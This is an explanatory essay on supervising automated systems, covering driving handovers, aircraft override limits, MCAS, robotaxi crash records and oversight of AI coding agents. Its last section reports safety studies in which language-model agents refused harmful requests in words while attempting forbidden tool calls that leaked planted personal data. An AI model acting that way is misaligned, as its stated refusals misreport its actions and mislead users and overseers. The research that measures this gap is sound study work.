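Critics object that Level 3 encourages people to stop paying attention and then relies on them in an emergency. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, gave up on handovers after tests around 2013. Its chief executive later told Reuters that people in the cars had napped, put on make-up and used their phones at up to 56 mph. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed more than 20. If the driver does not respond, the car may stop in a motorway lane, where other vehicles could hit it.

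Defenders of Level 3 can answer that the driver's job is easier than under Level 2. The car monitors the road and sounds an alert when the driver needs to take over, so the driver doesn't have to watch for hours for a rare failure. The car must also handle sudden hazards itself, such as another car cutting in. Manufacturers restrict the system to conditions they have tested, and Mercedes has said it accepts responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot causes when the driver uses it correctly. Under Level 2, the driver is usually still responsible for the car's mistakes.

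Much of this disagreement depends on how often a car fails without detecting the failure. When it requests a takeover in good time, ten seconds will usually be enough, and the car's ability to stop by itself provides a second safeguard. But if it doesn't detect a broken-down lorry, it won't request a takeover. A Level 2 driver at least has a duty to watch for such hazards, however poorly people do it, while a Level 3 driver may be reading.

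The Tesla crashes involve a Level 2 system, but they show how a car can fail to detect that it can't see properly. A manufacturer that wants to let drivers look away needs strong evidence that its car will detect such problems. Evidence that drivers respond promptly to alerts is not a substitute. Too few Level 3 cars are on the road for their crash records to provide that evidence.

### Airbus, Boeing and the right to override

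Aircraft designers have also had to decide whether pilots should always be able to overrule the machine. Airliners with electronic flight controls have software that keeps the aircraft within a safe "envelope" of speeds, angles and forces. Airbus and Boeing chose different rules for pilots who try to leave the envelope.

Airbus has used hard limits since the A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation, the software won't let the aircraft bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing used soft limits on the 777. When the aircraft banks past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder and bank further.

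Hard limits save time in an emergency. A pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb available, without judging how near the aircraft is to a stall. Soft limits are for emergencies that designers did not foresee. Supporters of soft limits often mention a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g, which damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. However, a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive.

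Hard limits are dangerous when the software receives wrong data. In 2008, faulty data on the angle of the airflow led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to protect the aircraft from a stall that was not happening. They pushed its nose down twice, injuring at least 119 people.

The ability to override a machine doesn't help much if pilots can't use it in time. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Pilots could stop it with two switches, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. Boeing assumed that a crew would respond within about four seconds. A US congressional committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

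Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Recognition failed in the first crash, because the crew did not identify the problem. Intervention failed in the second. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand.

### Supervising AI agents

People who use AI coding agents can either approve each action or let the agent run while they watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how Claude Code users chose between the two. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default.

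New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

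Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company thinks the extra interruptions indicate that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent.

The figures don't show that experienced users watch more closely, though. Someone who reviews each action before it runs can refuse it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so interruptions should become more common as automatic approval does. Suppose people interrupt only in automatically approved sessions, and all sessions have the same number of turns. New users would then interrupt 5/20, or 25 per cent, of the turns in those sessions, and experienced users 9/40, or about 22 per cent. Both assumptions are crude, but the calculation shows that the spread of automatic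 approval could explain the whole increase.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, 32 per cent of users' interruptions of AI agents supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came because users had already received enough help. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. A user who interrupts often may steer the work well and still miss a command that deletes a database.

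Experienced users therefore check less in advance, and nobody has measured whether they catch more errors while the agent runs. The change may still reduce safety only slightly, because the testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Users also have a practical reason to let agents run. Anthropic reports that users at businesses that adopted auto mode now submit about 25 per cent more code changes.

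Unlike a driver, an agent's supervisor can undo many mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products, were irreversible. A supervisor who reviews those actions only after the agent has taken them is too late to stop them.

Agents also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Like a Level 3 car, it decides when to involve a person, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

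### Remote staff and rules for whole fleets

A driverless robotaxi has nobody on board to take over. Waymo's robotaxis can request help from remote staff in confusing situations, such as a blocked road. The staff answer questions or suggest a route, but the car keeps control. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 of these staff on duty at a time for about 3,000 cars.

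At that ratio, nobody can watch each car, so the staff mostly respond to requests. Similarly, German law has since 2021 required a human "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, who does not have to monitor a vehicle continuously but must assess manoeuvres it proposes and be able to shut it down. Remote supervision therefore brings back human approval when the car requests help, but if the car does not detect its own error, there may be no human check before a crash.

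Sharing staff between cars also creates a new kind of failure, because one event can make thousands of cars ask for help at once, whereas drivers in separate cars rarely all become distracted together. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help twice an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. Those requests would keep 50 people busy on average, so a staff of 70 could handle them. If requests doubled, the work would need 100 people, and cars would start to queue.

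On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests caused delays. Some cars stood still in the road and added to the congestion.

A company can also supervise through rules that apply to every vehicle. It can keep the fleet off certain roads, suspend service in heavy rain, or change the software in all its cars after one of them makes a mistake. This works more slowly than a person at the wheel. A correction reaches every car and does not depend on anyone's attention, but it comes too late to help the first person harmed by a new kind of error.

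Fleet rules also depend on good records. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. AI companies have a similar problem with agents their customers build. Anthropic estimated that 73 per cent of the actions taken through its programming interface had a person involved in some way. But it had to use Claude to judge each action separately, because it could not reliably group a customer's requests into sessions. It could see an agent read a file or send a message without knowing what the agent had done before.

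## Carrying safety evidence from one stage to the next

A company that wants to take the safety drivers out of its cars has to show that the cars are safe without them, but most of its evidence comes from cars that had them. A hospital faces the same problem when it tests a program with doctors and then connects the program directly to a pump.

### What each test measures

Engineers usually test a component first, then the component with a person, and finally the machine acting by itself.

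| Test | What it measures | What may change at the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| A component on recorded data | How often its output is right | How well people use the output |
| Human and machine together | The errors left after the human's corrections | Whether anyone still makes those corrections |
| The machine alone, in a closed loop | The harm that follows when its actions change what it meets next | The roads, the software or the machine's authority |

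A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the next. For example, a program that is accurate when tested alone can still be part of a team that makes inaccurate decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone.

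In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap between performance on recorded data and performance when driving. They measured how closely neural networks predicted a driver's actions in recordings, then had the networks drive in a simulator. Two networks with the same prediction error could drive very differently. Averaging the error over recorded frames gives a steering mistake on an empty straight road the same weight as one beside a parked lorry.

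### Errors that a supervisor corrects

A supervised car crashes when it makes a dangerous error and the supervisor fails to catch it:

crash rate = rate of dangerous errors × (1 − catch rate)

The crash record alone doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the car and how much from the supervisor. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Miles per dangerous error | Catch rate | Miles per crash |
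|---|---|---|---|
| Original car, supervised | 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 million |
| Original car, no supervisor | 10,000 | 0% | 10,000 |
| Improved car, supervised | 100,000 | 98% | 5 million |
| Improved car, no supervisor | 100,000 | 0% | 100,000 |

The original car has an excellent record with a supervisor, but without one it would crash a thousand times as often. In the third row, engineers have cut the car's errors to a tenth, but crashes have doubled because the supervisor watches less closely. To keep the original crash rate, the supervisor would have to catch at least 99 per cent of the improved car's errors.

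Companies can uncover these hidden errors by studying each time a supervisor took over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a safety driver. Whenever the driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not. The paper lists 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, so a count of only the real ones would have missed more than 60 per cent of the total.

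Simulating what would have happened without each takeover is better than counting takeovers, because cautious supervisors often step in when the car would have handled the situation safely. But the result depends on how accurately the simulation predicts what other drivers and pedestrians would have done.

### Small errors in a closed loop

Engineers can train a car to drive by having it imitate a human expert's recorded driving. The rule it learns for choosing actions, called a policy, may make very few mistakes in situations like those in the recordings. But one small steering mistake can put the car closer to the kerb than the expert ever drove. The policy has no examples to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

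In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much loss this can cause. Suppose a trip has *T* steps, and the policy errs with probability *ε* at each step while it is still in situations the expert visited. Each step in trouble adds one unit of loss, and in the worst case the car never recovers from its first error.

1. The probability that the first error happens at any particular step is at most *ε*.
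2. If it happens at step *t*, the car is in trouble for that step and every later one, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps.
3. Adding up all the possible steps, the expected cost is at most *ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2.

The cost can therefore grow with the square of the trip's length, on the order of *εT*². If the car recovered from each error within one step, the cost would be about *εT*. With *ε* at 0.0001, the worst-case bound is about 0.5 for 100 steps and 50 for 1,000 steps. A car that adjusts its steering ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes.

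A test on recordings can't reveal this problem, because every frame puts the policy back where the expert was. The bound is a worst case, and many real systems recover from small errors.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The policy acts, and an expert says what the right action would have been in the situations the policy reached. Engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. In a kart-racing game, a policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track, and adding more of those laps did not help. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of retraining.

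The excess cost under DAgger grows roughly as *uεT*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. *u* is small if the expert can easily correct any mistake, but it can be as large as *T* if a mistake sends the car over a cliff. In that case, the excess cost can again grow with the square of the trip's length.

More recent theory shows that how fast errors grow depends heavily on the system. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that ordinary imitation can avoid quadratic growth. Their error bound grows only in proportion to *T* if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy applies the same rule at every step, and training uses logarithmic loss, a standard measure of error.

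*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when a policy chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, its error in use can be exponentially larger than its error in training, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. Committing to short sequences of actions or training on more varied demonstrations can avoid the problem.

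### MCAS and a change of authority

Safety evidence can also stop applying when designers give a machine more power. Boeing first designed MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could act only when both the aircraft's angle to the airflow and the g-force were high, and it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees.

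In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and let the software move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees at those speeds, about four times the previous limit. A wrong reading from one airflow sensor was now enough to trigger the software.

Boeing raised the limit because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further. The company judged that the hazard had not grown, but the first hazard assessment had covered a weaker system that was harder to trigger. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the aviation regulator's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

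Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unintended stabiliser movement within seconds. On that basis, it rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so they measured pilots' responses to that symptom alone. In the crashes, the sensor failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts, and the crews had to interpret all of these at once.

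When regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in late 2020, MCAS compared two sensors and acted only once each time the angle of attack became too high. Pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Boeing had reduced the software's authority, so safety depended less on how quickly a crew reacted.

### What a failure-free record can show

A company can avoid the problem of hidden errors by collecting evidence without a supervisor, but measuring rare harms takes a great many miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no worse than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

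If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the probability of travelling *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

With *r* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

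By the same formula, *n* miles without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n* per mile. In 2026 Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised without a "notable" safety incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Even taken at face value, that record is compatible with a rate of one notable incident every 127,000 miles.

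The calculation assumes that all the miles come from the same system under similar conditions, so strictly, a software update could restart the count. Waymo combines miles from many software versions because splitting them would leave too few for useful statistics. This is reasonable for estimating the fleet's overall record, but a serious fault in the latest version might barely affect the combined result.

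By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, close to the 275 million in the calculation, but the calculation also requires a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo's car did not cause the crash, but a count of all deaths regardless of fault has to include this one. Waymo acknowledges that it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes statistically.

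Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner. On the roads where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death. About 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a self-driving system's rate is no higher. But using these crashes to predict deaths assumes that deaths fall when these crashes do, and a new kind of machine could have few ordinary crashes and an occasional disastrous one.

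Simulation can supply some of the missing evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. These crashes all began with human mistakes, though, so they can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

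### Running silently beside a human

A machine can also process real inputs while a person makes all the decisions. Engineers record what the machine would have done and compare it with what the person did. Tesla announced in 2016 that it would use this method, which it calls "shadow mode", in customers' cars. Hospitals run similar silent trials of diagnostic programs.

In a silent trial, no supervisor corrects the machine's errors, so engineers can count them directly, and the errors harm nobody. But when the machine and the person differ, the machine isn't necessarily wrong, so someone has to work out which of them was right.

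Silent running works best for machines that only perceive. The program's output doesn't affect whether a patient has an infection, and later tests can often settle whether the program was right. For a program that chooses doses, a silent trial can show how often it would have ordered something plainly dangerous, but not how the patient's blood pressure would have responded to its dose, because the patient received the doctor's. Once the two doses differ, the patient's later readings reflect the doctor's choices rather than the program's, as with the policy tested on recordings.

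A silent trial also can't measure oversight, because the doctors never see the program's output. They may anchor on its advice once they see it. A hospital that starts displaying recommendations after a silent trial therefore still has to test the doctors and the program together.

### Safety cases that state their assumptions

Engineers can use a safety case to state which evidence they expect to carry over. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For a driverless taxi, one claim might be that the car can stop safely when it can't determine what to do. In making that claim, engineers could be assuming that the car stays off motorways, that remote staff answer within 30 seconds, and that the braking software hasn't changed.

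Stating these assumptions lets the company monitor them and act before anyone is hurt. If remote staff start taking two minutes to answer, as might happen when a power cut leaves many cars needing help at once, the company can suspend the service. Engineers can also see which analysis to redo after a change. A safety case for MCAS could have listed a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees and a pilot response within four seconds. Raising the limit to 2.5 degrees would then have invalidated a written assumption.

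A safety case can also become paperwork that supports a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They were wrong to carry that evidence over, because the aircraft had gained new equipment and duties in that time. An independent reviewer who looks for reasons the argument might be wrong can reduce this risk.

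### California's staged permits

California requires both staged testing and a safety case. Under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Most companies need 50,000 miles with a driver before driverless testing and another 50,000 before deployment (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase, but companies can drive many of those miles in other states.

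These distances are too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash rule out only rates above about 60 crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety paper (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reports that human drivers had about four police-reported crashes per million miles in the places it studied. A car that crashed ten times as often as that would still have about a 13 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

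The mileage requirement can therefore screen out very bad systems, but most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case. The California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require evidence on hardware and software faults, the limits of the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The department may ask outside experts to review this evidence. A company must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the roads and conditions it has declared, which turns one of the safety case's main assumptions into a technical limit.

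The evidence California asks for also depends on whether a person is the fallback. For Level 3 cars, where a person takes over, companies report system failures that affect driving. For Levels 4 and 5, they report cars that became immobilised. They report hard braking for all three levels. These events are more common than crashes and can reveal problems sooner.

Before granting a deployment permit, the department must find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define this term, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does give a comparison, requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

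Companies need an amended permit for seven kinds of change, including a change in the level of automation or in the days of operation. Most also have to update the safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles. MCAS needed this kind of review when its authority grew. However, companies can drive those miles with or without a safety driver. If they use one and the department looks only at crashes, the driver's corrections could hide the new version's mistakes.

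### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo now has a large record of cars driving without a safety driver, so the comparison with human drivers doesn't depend on how many mistakes a safety driver caught. Remote staff can still advise the cars. The figures below come from Waymo and cover city streets in five areas through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
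| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The company adjusts the human figures for where in each city its cars drive. It also adjusts the human figure for crashes causing any injury, to account for those that people don't report to the police.

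Teoh and colleagues checked Waymo's record independently for 2021 to 2024, though they still used the company's mileage. Companies had to report even very minor incidents to federal regulators, including many that a human driver would never have reported. The researchers therefore read each report and discarded incidents they judged a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. This removed 78 per cent of the incidents in their final sample, which covered several companies. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

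Two different methods both find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the advantage depends on how the human rate is calculated. For San Francisco, Waymo puts that rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use, whereas Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area. They still found that Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was about 76 per cent lower than the human rate.

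About half of the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't account for the whole difference, because crashes without injuries were also less common. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate. The years they studied included no driverless miles on motorways, so their evidence from city streets would not cover a crash at 65 mph. Waymo still leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them.

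### Tesla's supervised and driverless records

Tesla's largest record comes from a different arrangement, in which the car drives and its owner supervises. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the company claimed about five million miles per major collision in North America with FSD (Supervised). That is about 0.2 major collisions per million miles, but it measures the car and driver together. Much of that safety could come from drivers who correct the car, as with the supervised car that crashed once in ten million miles.

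Tesla's comparisons with human drivers are also flawed. Executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, a Reuters investigation found that this figure came from comparing Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed with all American crashes, including minor ones. The comparison also used the average American car, which is older than a Tesla and has fewer safety features. Two senators asked NHTSA to review the claim.

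Tesla now bases its national comparison on crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. This is a closer match, though a car can need towing without its airbags deploying. The company considers a comparison with manually driven Teslas more direct, because the cars and sensors are the same. But owners choose when to use FSD and can take over where the driving looks difficult, so FSD miles and manual miles may differ in risk.

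Tesla's robotaxis are a more direct test of whether supervised evidence carries over. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with employees in the cars as safety monitors. Tesla reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the distance at about 800,000 miles, which gives about one crash every 57,000 miles.

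Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of the company, counted 24 driverless crashes in federal reports through September over nearly two million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. The table compares these figures with Waymo's.

| Record | Who could intervene | Roads | What counts as a crash | Crashes per million miles |
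|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Remote staff, by advice | City streets | Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 |
| Tesla FSD (Supervised), November 2025 | Owner at the wheel | Mostly highways | "Major" collision | About 0.2 |
| Waymo, 2021–2024 | Remote staff, by advice | City streets | Federal report under older, broader rules | About 7.4 |
| Tesla robotaxis with monitors | Employee in the car, and remote staff, who could drive | Austin | Federal report under newer, narrower rules | About 17.5 |
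| Tesla robotaxis without monitors | Remote staff, who could drive | Several cities | Federal report under newer, narrower rules | About 12 |

The first two rows are roughly comparable, because Tesla's "major" collisions are mainly those in which airbags or other restraints deployed. Waymo's rate is about a quarter of Tesla's, even though Waymo's cars had no driver and kept to city streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile. Restraints such as seat-belt tensioners can deploy in milder crashes than airbags, which may explain part of the gap.

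The other three rows count federal reports. Waymo's figure comes from the 372 driverless incidents in Teoh and colleagues' sample, which left out events such as scrapes in car parks. Restoring a proportionate share of those would raise Waymo's rate to about 10. Since June 2025, federal rules have excluded many minor contacts, so Tesla's figures should be lower for the same driving, but they are higher than Waymo's. Tesla's record appears worse, but its mileage figures are approximate, and with only 24 crashes, chance could explain much of the difference.

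Tesla's rate appears to have fallen from 17.5 to about 12 after it removed the monitors. With so few crashes, this could be chance, and Tesla also changed its software and expanded to new places, so the drop doesn't show that the monitors were unnecessary. Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month between May and July, nine in August and six in September, but without monthly mileage nobody can tell whether the crash rate rose or the cars just drove more.

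Even without the monitors, people still do some of the driving. A remote operator was driving in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five, so its crash reports mix the software's driving with the remote operators' driving.

Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which number about 1,000, speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

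Teoh and colleagues want federal rules to require companies to report their mileage by month and place, and to separate supervised miles from driverless ones. Researchers could then compare a company's crash rate on the same streets just before and after it removed its safety drivers.

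## Whether text-based safety tests predict what AI agents do

Companies that turn a language model into an agent have the same problem as companies that take the safety driver out of a car, because much of their safety evidence was collected under different conditions. Most safety tests of language models score what a model writes. A tester sends a harmful request, such as a demand for someone else's medical records, and checks whether the model refuses, but an agent built on that model may be able to fetch the records.

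### Answers and tool calls

When a chatbot answers a question, a person decides what to do with the answer, but an agent can change something outside the conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the program that runs tools for it. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format, and the harness carries out the call. The same model therefore writes both the answer and the call, and one reply can refuse the user's request in text while also containing a command that carries it out.

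A nurse can reject a wrong dose that a chatbot recommends. If an agent sends that dose to the infusion pump, the wording of its reply makes no difference to the patient.

A chat test needs only a set of requests and a way to recognise refusals. A test of actions also needs tools, data for the tools to return, and rules for which calls are forbidden. Researchers usually build imitation tools so that a failure harms nobody. The first experiment below cost only about $120 in fees to model providers for 17,420 test runs.

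### Refusing in words while making the call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of the leading models of February 2026. It gave them simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Most requests sought forbidden data, some through tricks such as role-play. The rest asked for permitted data, as a control.

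The researchers also varied the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's request. One version was neutral. A second told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and a third encouraged it to use tools freely. They scored each run on four measures:

- Tool-call safety: the model attempted no forbidden call.
- Text safety: its final message refused the request and contained none of the personal data that the researchers had planted.
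- GAP: the final message was safe, but the model had attempted a forbidden call.
- LEAK: the model attempted a forbidden call and its final message revealed planted personal data.

The table gives the share of runs with forbidden requests, in per cent.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral instructions | No forbidden call, safety instructions | GAP, safety instructions | LEAK, safety instructions |
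|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 7 | 19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 5 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 7 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 6 | 22 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 4 | 31 |

Under the safety instructions, models attempted a forbidden call in about 1,600 of roughly 4,500 runs. In 219 runs, about 5 per cent of the total, they combined a forbidden call with a refusal. In most runs with a forbidden call, therefore, the final message was not a clean refusal, and someone reading it might have noticed a problem.

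Some models' refusals were much less reliable under other instructions. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude's good results came largely from not using the tools. Under neutral instructions, it made no calls in 74 per cent of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models did badly, with only 11 to 24 per cent of those runs free of forbidden calls.

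Some of the 219 cases are less alarming than they sound. The harness runs a tool call before the model writes its final message, so a model might fetch a file, find that it is confidential and decline to pass it on. Fetching the file may already break the rules, but revealing it would be worse. In a third of the runs, software also blocked forbidden calls, so a model that then told the user it couldn't help may just have been reporting the block.

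### The same request with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira compared what a model said with the tool calls it made in the same run. This can show that a refusal is unreliable, but not whether an earlier chat test would have predicted the tool call. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested chat and tool use separately in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: one for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one that added pressure to use the tools. They gave these to five models whose internal workings are open to researchers.

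Their main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call) / (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 75.3 per cent of the 384 requests in chat, or about 289. When it had tools available and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52 per cent. A company that had tested the model only in chat would have counted all 289 as safe.

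The published rates also allow a comparison with the requests that each model did not refuse in chat, which is in the last column.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

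A refusal in chat has some predictive value, since every model made unsafe calls less often after refusing. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was about half as high after a refusal, but Qwen's was only ten percentage points lower, so its refusals predicted little. The two models would have looked equally safe in a chat test, with refusal rates of 75 and 76 per cent, but Qwen's refusals were followed by unsafe calls more than twice as often as Llama's.

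Command R has the lowest divergence, but it called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It made calls on 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama. A model that rarely uses its tools will look safe on this measure but may not be much use as an agent.

Added pressure raised the divergence in Qwen and Mistral but not in the other three models. Safety reminders in the standing instructions had a larger effect, cutting Gemma's divergence from 25 to 3 per cent and Qwen's from 63 to 39 per cent compared with neutral instructions.

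### A refusal signal that weakens

Cartagena and Teixeira suspect the gap comes from training. Developers mostly reward models for refusing in words, and a model's choice of tool call may depend on partly separate internal processes. Gupta and colleagues looked for signs of this.

A language model converts each request into long lists of numbers before it writes anything. Gupta and colleagues averaged those numbers separately for harmful and harmless chat requests, and used the difference between the two averages to define a "harmful" direction. They could then measure how far any new request lay in that direction, which they treated as a signal linked to refusal.

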